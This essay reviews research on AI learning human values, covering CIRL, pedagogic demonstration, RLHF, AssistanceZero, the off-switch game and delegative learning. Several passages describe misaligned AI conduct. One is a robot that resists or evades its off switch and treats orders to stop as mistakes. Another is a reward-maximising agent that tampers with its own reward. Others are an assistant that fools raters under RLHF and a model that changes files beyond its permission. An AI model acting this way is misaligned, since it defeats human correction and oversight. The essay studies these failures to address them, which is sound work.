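But the proposal doesn't explain how caregiving works. Gopnik says that caregivers "somehow" turn out independent people, and an engineer would need to know how. Evolution gives children a great deal to start with, including attachment to the people who look after them and distress at being left out. A parent's frown works because the child minds it, so it would have no effect on a machine without such feelings. If engineers had to build those feelings in first, they would have to decide what the machine should care about, which is much of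 the original problem.

The method may also not be reliable. Gopnik says that human goals have by and large served the whole community, "at least, so far", but loving parents have raised cruel children, and many ordinary children reject what their parents hold most dear. Gopnik sees the freedom to reject inherited values as an advantage, since if nobody could revise them, a society would still have the values of its distant ancestors. People who want a machine to respect their wishes may find that freedom less attractive. A teenager who rejects her parents' values is one person among billions, with police, employers and friends to restrain her, while developers might run a million copies of a machine that had rejected ours.

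Caregiving also involves inference in both directions. The child learns from a parent who knows more, which supports the defenders of IRL. But the parent has to work out what the child needs from crying, pointing and tantrums, partly by using knowledge the child lacks. A mother may realise that her son is tired rather than angry about the colour of his cup, although he would deny it. Here the observer is more competent than the person observed, and needs to be. Gopnik's other examples, teachers and therapists, similarly help people formulate goals they could not have put into words. They can also overstep, which is why she describes a difficult balance between guidance and autonomy. A therapist who decides that her client's marriage is a mistake may be right, or she may have misread his values as a symptom.

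## Experts who teach on purpose

A mother teaching her son to tie his shoelaces slows down, exaggerates each loop and waits for him to catch up, none of which she would do when tying her own. This leaves him less to figure out, though he is no cleverer than before. In standard IRL, the learner assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were watching. If experts can make their behavior easier to understand, the learner may need less skill than the objection implies, although the expert then needs some skill at teaching.

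### A reward that both players share and only one knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the example of making coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently while a robot watches teaches it very little. They would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot could also ask what a button does, or make coffee under supervision, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

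CIRL, the game in which human and robot share a reward that only the human knows, allows for all of this. At each step both players see the current state and choose an action, and the next state depends on both actions. A set of numbers θ describes what the human wants, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

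where *a*ᴴ is the human's action and *a*ᴿ the robot's. The rules don't mention teaching or learning. But the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows what she wants earns more reward for both of them.

In the main example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51.

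If she acts as a plain expert, she makes two staples, because two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. The robot can tell that she prefers staples but not by how much. Averaging over the possibilities, it estimates that a staple is worth 0.75, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each.

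| What she makes | What the robot then makes | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 × 0.51 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 × 0.49 + 51 × 0.51 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 × 0.49 = 45.08 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains about 4.1 overall. The same reasoning applies whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 to her, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's responses are still its best options even if it knows she chooses this way, so neither player has a reason to change.

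The example proves that acting as an expert can be a poor way to teach, but the average benefit of teaching is small. If every value of θ is equally likely, a woman who never teaches gets 69 on average, and one who teaches gets about 69.27. A robot that knew θ exactly would add only another 0.006, so her single action conveys nearly everything the robot can use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human moved around for the first half of the game while the robot watched, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. A human who acted as a plain expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. A human who taught also visited other good areas. She chose her path τ by the rule

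$$\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big[\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2\big]$$

The first term is the reward she earns on the path. The second is a penalty for any difference between the path's feature totals, φ(τ), and the totals the robot would expect from someone with her reward, φ_θ. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to be clear to the robot.

The researchers tested 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, and the robot always used maximum-entropy IRL. When the human taught, the robot inferred the reward function more accurately and lost less reward, and the advantage was larger with 3 features. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same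 best path.

This human knew exactly how the robot would interpret her. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of strategies, they also assume that the two players can agree on them before the game begins. Real people have to guess how a robot will interpret their behaviour.

### How people behave when someone is watching

People change their behaviour when they want to be understood. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move around a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal performed after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that pointed less towards the other goals. People showing the goal to a partner took it in 1.82 out of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05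 for those only doing the task. The people who were showing did this even though anyone who watched to the end would see which goal they reached.

In a second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took a direct route to the finish. People who were demonstrating it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task.

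Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which inferred the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. The algorithm treated both groups the same way and was not told that anyone was teaching, so all of the improvement came from the experts. This is good evidence that a stronger party can make the inference easier for a weaker one.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up in order to teach, because the two groups earned about the same number of points. In the reviews NIPS published for *Showing versus doing* (2016), one reviewer of a draft pointed out that a longer path over safe tiles loses no points. The woman with the paperclips had to accept a small loss, and a surgeon who slows down to teach a student may face a larger one.

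### When the learner expects to be taught

A learner that knows the expert is teaching can also learn from what the expert chooses not to do. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) describe a man making soup with a robot that thinks he wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and at one point he waits when he could have added some. The robot reasons that if he wanted salad, he would have added the spinach to make this clear, so he must want soup. A robot using standard IRL sees the same actions but fails to work out what he wants.

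In their model, the man chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. The robot allows for this when it interprets his actions. His best action and the right interpretation of it depend on each other, so the researchers have to solve for both together.

They tested the model in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one. As before, α measures how reliably the human chooses the better action.

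| Simulated human | Standard IRL | Human who teaches, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| α = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| α = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

In this kitchen, a human who taught but made some mistakes did better (97 per cent) than one who made no mistakes but didn't teach (71 per cent). But the simulated humans behaved exactly as the robot expected, and Fisac and colleagues note that a pair can settle on more than one code. If a man has a red button and a blue one, pressing red could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue object", as long as he and the robot understand it the same way.

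Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They imagine a robot that watches a woman to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed and she isn't teaching, she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. If it is allowed and she is teaching, she always takes the grass to show this. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her take the pavement. A *literal* robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A *pedagogic* robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero. If grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot will avoid the grass unnecessarily.

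They proved that the pedagogic robot's mistake is the worse one in any game where both players share a reward. Write U for the reward that a pair earns, with the human named first and the robot second. From worst to best, the four pairs are

$$U_{\text{not teaching, pedagogic}}\le U_{\text{not teaching, literal}}\le U_{\text{teaching, literal}}\le U_{\text{teaching, pedagogic}}$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of human it expects. The middle one holds because a human who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who acts without considering it. A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught therefore does no better than one that fails to notice that it is being taught, and may do worse.

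Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that the model of a teacher better described only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. The other 30 per cent behaved more like people just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

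A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better, but it didn't help the robot infer their rewards more accurately either. Milli and Dragan prove that a more predictive model can be worse for inferring goals, as in the case of the woman who did boring work for 99 days.

The results for real people therefore support having the expert teach more strongly than they support having the learner expect to be taught. It seems best to encourage people to teach while the robot interprets them literally. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots might be better for this reason.

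### When the human doesn't play the expected strategy

In the cooking game, misjudging how reliable the human is does the robot little harm, as long as the human teaches. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, trained robots to expect either a perfect human or an error-prone one, then paired them with both kinds. The pairs cooked the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught. Without teaching, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with a perfect human and about 40 per cent with an error-prone one.

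A cook who is teaching still has to make dinner, so most of his actions make sense even to a robot that has misunderstood the lesson. Hadfield-Menell also studied a game in which the robot makes the choice and the human's actions only send it a message. The human can then use a very efficient code, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, the pair can do arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, the robot picks whatever the human likes least.

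Other mistakes are more worrying because more observation doesn't correct them. In CIRL, the robot knows everything about the human except her preferences, and it assumes that she plays the best possible strategy given those preferences. Suppose a man gives up on a crossword because he can't solve the last clue. The robot knows the answer and could give him a hint with a little effort. But it assumes that if he wanted to finish, he would have filled in the answer himself, so it concludes that he doesn't care about finishing and withholds the hint.

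The same assumption can lead a robot to treat deception as acceptable. If it paints over a crack in a wall and the owner accepts the work, it may infer that he doesn't mind hidden cracks, because an owner who minded and played the best strategy would have checked. Similarly, a woman might prefer the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach. A robot that offers her only the beach and the mountains will see consistent choices and become confident of a ranking she doesn't have. These people aren't choosing at random, so they differ from Boltzmann-rational humans, like those in the cooking game, who make random mistakes.

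An expert also can't teach what she doesn't yet know. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a woman who has tried neither coffee nor tea and will enjoy only one of them. The drink she enjoys gives her a reward of 1, and making it herself reduces her reward by 0.1. If the robot watches which drink she makes on the first day and makes her the same one every day after that, it will be copying a guess, and she will get an average of 0.5 a day. Without the robot, she would soon find out which she likes and get 0.9 a day. The robot does best by making her a drink first, so that she can find out what she likes, and then letting her choose. After the second day she gets 1 a day.

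### Telling instead of showing

The woman with the paperclips could have told the robot that she valued paperclips and staples almost equally. She could then have made two staples while the robot made 50 of each, for a total value of 51.02. This is slightly better than teaching by example, because she wouldn't have had to give up anything on her own turn.

Telling works only if the learner understands the words as the speaker means them. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a game in which a teacher and a learner may perceive different things. It reports that these differences harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. For example, a gardener might tell a colour-blind helper to pick only the red berries. He would do better if he watched her pick a few from the right bush, but he wouldn't learn from watching that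 he should leave a third of them for the birds. A machine whose sensors differ from human senses is in a similar position, so it may need both demonstrations and instructions.

People also leave things out when they say what they want. Hadfield-Menell describes inverse reward design, in which the robot treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, without considering that it might meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally might walk across the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that the reward was written for an environment without lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no information about that value, and a cautious robot will go round.

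In simulations, robots that used inverse reward design crossed lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled the ground as grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robots using inverse reward design faced a harder inference problem, since they had to find a reward that matched the behaviour on the labelled ground and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

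People find it easier to specify a reward for one situation at a time. Hadfield-Menell asked 30 people to set the weights of a robot's reward function, either for five grids together or for each grid separately. When they set the weights for each grid separately, the robot combined the answers, treating each as evidence of a single underlying reward. The separate method took people less time and produced better behaviour in new grids. People also rated it easier, at 5.5 compared with 2.4 on a seven-point scale. A test with 60 people and a simulated robot arm gave similar results.

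### Judging what the learner has done

People can often recognise a good result that they could neither produce nor describe, as the woman who ranked three soups did. Developers rely on this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training AI assistants. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to these judgements instead of to demonstrations, usually with the formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. They then train the assistant to earn more of that reward.

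Learning from people's judgments is the clearest case in which the learner can surpass its teachers, since they never have to demonstrate the task, but they do have to judge correctly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that an assistant can fool people into approving of unhelpful actions, so the training rewards deception. They add that developers usually ask people to rate a single answer, which discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant.

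Suppose a learner designs kitchens, and homeowners compare its designs. A homeowner can see which kitchen looks better but not which has safer wiring. If the learner saves money on the wiring and spends it on nicer tiles, homeowners might choose the unsafe kitchen 60 times in 100. With α at 1, the learner infers that the unsafe design is worth

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

more to them than the safe one. Asking ten times as many homeowners would only make it more certain of this. An electrician could correct it by inspecting the wiring, even if she could never have designed the kitchen. The advantage of learning from judgements ends when nobody can inspect the part that matters.

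### A building assistant in Minecraft

CIRL avoids this incentive to deceive in principle, because the robot's reward depends on what the human wants and not on her approval. But for years researchers could solve only very small CIRL games, also known as assistance games. Hadfield-Menell reports an improved algorithm that solved a cooking game with seven ingredients, which two other methods could not solve with the same amount of computation.

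Laidlaw and colleagues moved to a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Only the human sees the blueprint of a house, but both the human and the assistant can place or remove blocks. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, it still built only 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have a reason to stop the human from building.

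The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess, and uses the predictions to estimate how many points each sequence would earn. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the human had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so it needed the search only during training.

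To train the assistant, the researchers needed a realistic simulated human. Models that had learned to build by reinforcement learning alone worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, just as strong chess engines predict human moves badly. A model trained to imitate 18 recorded building sessions by five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a simulated human that combined imitation with search. That model finished 75 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people.

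The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper.

| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

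The assistant treats the human as a fixed part of its environment, so this doesn't test how people and machines adapt their strategies to each other. But correcting a mistake is a simple form of teaching, and it is more practical than the carefully chosen demonstrations in the office-supplies game. The person doesn't have to plan a lesson or guess what the assistant believes, because the mistake shows what the assistant has misunderstood.

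The assistant had also learned what houses usually look like before it encountered a new one, because the researchers compared its guesses with the actual blueprints of many houses during training. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about what people value.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the method to language models. Developers would write descriptions of many tasks, have one model play a user who wants help with them, and have another judge whether the assistant completed each task. The judge would see the task description, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. For programming tasks, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user would miss. Somebody would still have to write tests that catch those bugs, or be able to tell when the judge was wrong.

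## Whether the learner must be powerful before it has learned our values

If only a very capable machine can make sense of human values, a machine must become very capable before it can learn them, and it could do serious harm in the meantime. Developers couldn't avoid this by teaching the values to a weaker machine first, because it wouldn't understand them.

The toddlers who pulled Meltzoff's dumbbell apart are evidence that a learner doesn't need much competence to infer simple goals. The premise that the learner must be powerful first is more plausible when it has to infer everything a person values. A learner that watches a woman vote, nurse her mother and turn down a promotion has to know something about politics, illness and offices before it can tell what she wanted.

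The argument also assumes that competence alone doesn't give a machine the right aims. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* warns that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers had programmed it, which might fit their intentions poorly. Such a machine could understand people very well and use that knowledge to pursue other aims.

Most people who have replied accept both points but dispute that the machine would do harm while learning. A newly hired nurse is highly skilled before she knows what her patients want, and she is safe because she asks them.

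### Letting people switch the machine off

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off because, as Russell put it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the same is true of a machine whose goal is to serve a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

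Suppose a robot tidying a woman's attic finds a box of old letters. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that throwing them away would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she treasures them and would lose 30.

| What the robot does | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Throws the letters away at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Tells her and waits | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

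By waiting, the robot gains 6 over its next-best option. If the person always decides correctly, the gain for an action worth *U* to her is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

which is the smaller of the good she might approve (8 in the attic) and the harm she might prevent (6). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot benefits from waiting because her decision tells it something about the letters. If lightning had a 50 per cent chance of switching it off, whatever the letters meant to her, waiting would be worth only 1.

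People also make mistakes. If the woman gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, so the robot should still wait unless she is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that she doesn't want the letters, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so it should ask her only if she is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, it should ask her only if she is never wrong.

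Sometimes this is what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a person whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

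Here π is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and C is the event that she overrules its best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

A learner that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified. Designers could make it less confident than its evidence warrants, but then it would ask about every small decision. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

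*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which a person sends the robot information about her preferences and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate them. If she is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if the model allows for uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result for agents that only maximise the expected value of a given reward. Such an agent has no reason to accept shutdown, because it would receive no reward afterwards, whereas if it tampered with its own reward it would receive more than twice the largest ordinary reward at every later step.

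Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an important limitation because the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, read the letters, and then decide without the person. A more capable learner is likely to have more of these sources.

### When the learner's uncertainty leaves out the truth

Deferring also depends on the learner being uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a game in which it isn't. We can illustrate his numbers with a farm robot choosing between two pesticides. The mild one is worth 1 to the farmer. The strong one is worth 2 if she doesn't care about the local bees and −50 if she does, and the robot considers the two cases equally likely. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so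 that the robot counts dead bees as a benefit and values the strong pesticide at 54 if she cares about them.

A robot with the sign error assigns the strong pesticide an expected value of at least 2, whatever the farmer wants. Its model allows for people occasionally giving wrong orders, so it treats any order to stop as a mistake. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and the farmer cares about bees, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so she would do better without the robot, whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns a value of 0 to being off and at least 2 to spraying.

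If the programmers instead build the robot so that it has to obey the switch, the farmer can order the mild pesticide and shut the robot down if it picks up the strong one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the switch might spray from somewhere she can't reach it. A large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down too. Stuart Armstrong had suggested giving the robot a reward equal to what it would have received by carrying on. In Carey's game, a simple version works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

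A trial period might not reveal the fault either. Suppose the robot follows the farmer's orders for a month and takes over only if it has learned to predict them. If it can't tell two bottles apart, it will see her choose "the bottle" every day and predict her choice perfectly. After it takes over, it will use the wrong bottle indefinitely.

Carey chose these numbers to make his point, so they are not evidence of how likely such errors are. But his example shows that a learner uncertain about human values will not always accept correction. The learner has to consider the truth possible, and no amount of skill at planning or observation ensures that. Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

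A learner that acts while it is still learning might also influence what it learns. *Uninfluenceable agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that doesn't know which of two goals is correct. It can wait for a person to tell it, or choose one at random. Each goal is equally likely either way, but only the person's answer depends on a fact outside the agent's control. In CIRL the human's reward is fixed from the start, so in principle the robot can only discover it. One participant in the discussion below the post suspects that in practice the robot could still influence what it learns, as in almost any learning process that involves people.

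### Handing risky choices to an advisor

The off switch lets a person stop a plan the machine has already chosen. In Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner can instead ask an advisor to choose for it. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, which the learner doesn't know at first.

Kosoy is mainly concerned with traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. A beginner who picks wild mushrooms by trial and error may die, but one who avoids every unfamiliar mushroom will never learn to pick any. By asking an expert, the beginner can find out which mushrooms are safe and which are worth having. The learner asks the expert when acting alone looks too risky, and otherwise acts alone.

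Kosoy proves a *regret bound* for this learner, meaning that its average loss shrinks towards zero, as with the new film subscriber. The share of choices it needs to delegate also shrinks. A reader calculates below the post that the learner delegates no more than about *t*^(2/3) choices, where *t* is roughly the number of choices it plans ahead for. Ignoring constants, that is 100 choices in 1,000 (10 per cent), but 10,000 in a million (1 per cent).

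The advisor can make mistakes, but must be more likely to choose the best action than any other, and must become more reliable as the learner plans further ahead. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, the learner ends up doing about as well as possible according to those beliefs. For example, if the advisor is wrong about a mushroom, the learner has no protection against that mistake.

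In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy asks much less of the advisor, who only has to avoid catastrophes and have some chance of doing something nearly optimal. For example, a forager might never pick a poisonous mushroom, usually bring home bland ones, and find chanterelles one day in twenty. A learner that tastes what she brings back will discover that chanterelles are best and pick them every day, becoming a better forager than she is without risking its life.

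However, this learner observes the reward directly, by tasting the mushrooms. When the learner must also infer the reward, Kosoy's proof needs the more reliable advisor. The result for the merely sane advisor is good evidence that a learner can safely become more capable than its teacher, but not that it can learn her values while doing so.

Critics have asked how any human could advise a much more capable agent. An advisor who behaves sensibly when left alone may not do so once the agent has begun a plan the advisor can't follow, such as building a nuclear reactor. Kosoy accepts that this is a real problem and proposes that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent can read and add to. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how reactors work, so an agent that takes only actions the advisor might take would have to write that explanation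 before building one.

When a critic replied that this amounts to requiring transparency, Kosoy said the advantage was that designers would not need a separate method to provide it. She had not yet analysed the idea formally. I think it also depends on the advisor being able to tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one.

Kosoy also concedes that the merely sane advisor is unrealistic, because no human can avoid every catastrophe, and one purpose of a powerful AI system would be to prevent those that people can't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2019), which announces a published version of her work, mentions a variant in which the agent can handle catastrophes that the advisor could not. All these guarantees assume that one of the learner's initial hypotheses is true, so they would not cover Carey's farm robot, which never considers the right reward.

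### What language models learn before they act

In the order-of-events argument, a machine becomes powerful first and studies people afterwards. Developers of language models have partly reversed this order. They train a model on a vast amount of human writing before they train it to carry out long tasks, so it encounters many descriptions of what people want, regret and forgive before it can do much about any of them. Such a model can explain why a woman might keep a box of old letters, even if it couldn't run a household for a day.

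This weakens the premise that only a very powerful system could understand human values, although understanding what people write about their values is easier than knowing how one person would trade those values off. It is also hard to get a model to apply what it has learned. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the judgements of weaker ones, predicting which answers people prefer was the task on which the strong models made the least progress.

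A model that understands its instructions may still not follow them. For example, it might correctly list the files it has permission to change, then change others to finish a task. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a more general fear, that current training methods produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. The same drives might lead to disaster in unfamiliar situations or in a more powerful system.

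Chess programs have been far stronger than any human expert for years, and no one can reliably check their best moves. They have done no harm because their goal is fixed and their moves affect only the game. A system's competence is therefore a poor measure of the danger it poses before it has learned our values. How much the system can affect matters more, and developers have some control over that.

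### Choices that nobody has faced

The more a system can affect, the more it needs to know about outcomes that no one has shown a preference about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour contains no evidence of this preference. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like because millions of other people have listened to them, but no such records exist for a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

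Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin must value, such as health. A learner could do the same, because people value many outcomes for what they lead to. In simplified form, the value of an outcome *o* is

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i\Big(E[V(x_i)\mid o]-E[V(x_i)\mid \text{not } o]\Big)$$

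where *r* is what *o* is worth for its own sake and each *x* is something that *o* makes more or less likely. The person's own beliefs supply the probabilities.

His example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she dislikes the needle by 2 units and believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If she gets it anyway, avoiding flu must be worth at least 2/0.06, or about 33 units, to her. The learner can then put a minimum value on an option she has never chosen and that may not exist yet, such as a nasal spray that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The spray would be worth at least 0.09 × 33, or about 3 units, provided she doesn't mind using it.

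An IRL learner that had only a list of rewards for outcomes might infer that Miriam likes being vaccinated. It would then keep booking appointments for her even after the virus changed and the vaccine stopped working. De Font-Reaulx attributes this error to the practice of representing values as a single utility function, which records how much someone values an outcome but not why.

De Font-Reaulx's proposal could help a learner infer some values that behaviour doesn't reveal. The commuter's choices can't reveal whether she likes sunny days, because she has no influence over the weather. But if the learner knows that she grows tomatoes and gets sunburned easily, it can make a reasonable guess. De Font-Reaulx also expects a learner to infer easily that people want to avoid unprecedented catastrophes, since these would destroy so much else that they value.

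The proposal seems to work less well when a new choice sets two basic values against each other. For example, a treatment might let a man live to 300 but erase his childhood memories. He values both a long life and his memories, but nothing he has done shows how much of one he would give up for the other, and he may not know himself. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* goes further, arguing that people's values about things like the long-run future of the universe don't yet exist in enough detail to act on, and form only as people reflect. IRL assumes that values cause behaviour, so it can't recover values that people haven't formed. If we had a process of reflection that we trusted to form them, we could use it directly to decide what the machine should do.

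Another participant replied that the values must already exist implicitly in the brain's workings, since otherwise nobody would have reason to care what the reflection produced. The commenter answered that a person can care now about reflecting well without yet having the values that will result.

Narrower values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, probably already exist, and the commenter thinks IRL should be able to recover most of them. But people want many things as means to other ends, and these wants may seem incoherent to a machine that is smarter than they are. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a similar question, whether a machine should help a man smoke if he smokes only because he believes it is harmless.

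People's wish to be able to overrule their machines is a more troubling case. They want this partly because they expect better results that way. A machine that predicted with high confidence that it could get them better results by itself might treat this wish as a mistake, like the smoker's, and ignore it.

The commenter sees two possible solutions. One is to work out how a machine can serve the practical wishes of someone less capable than itself, a problem that remains unsolved. The other is to make sure whoever oversees the learner is smarter than it is at every stage. That would reverse the original objection, because the expert would have to be smarter than the learner.
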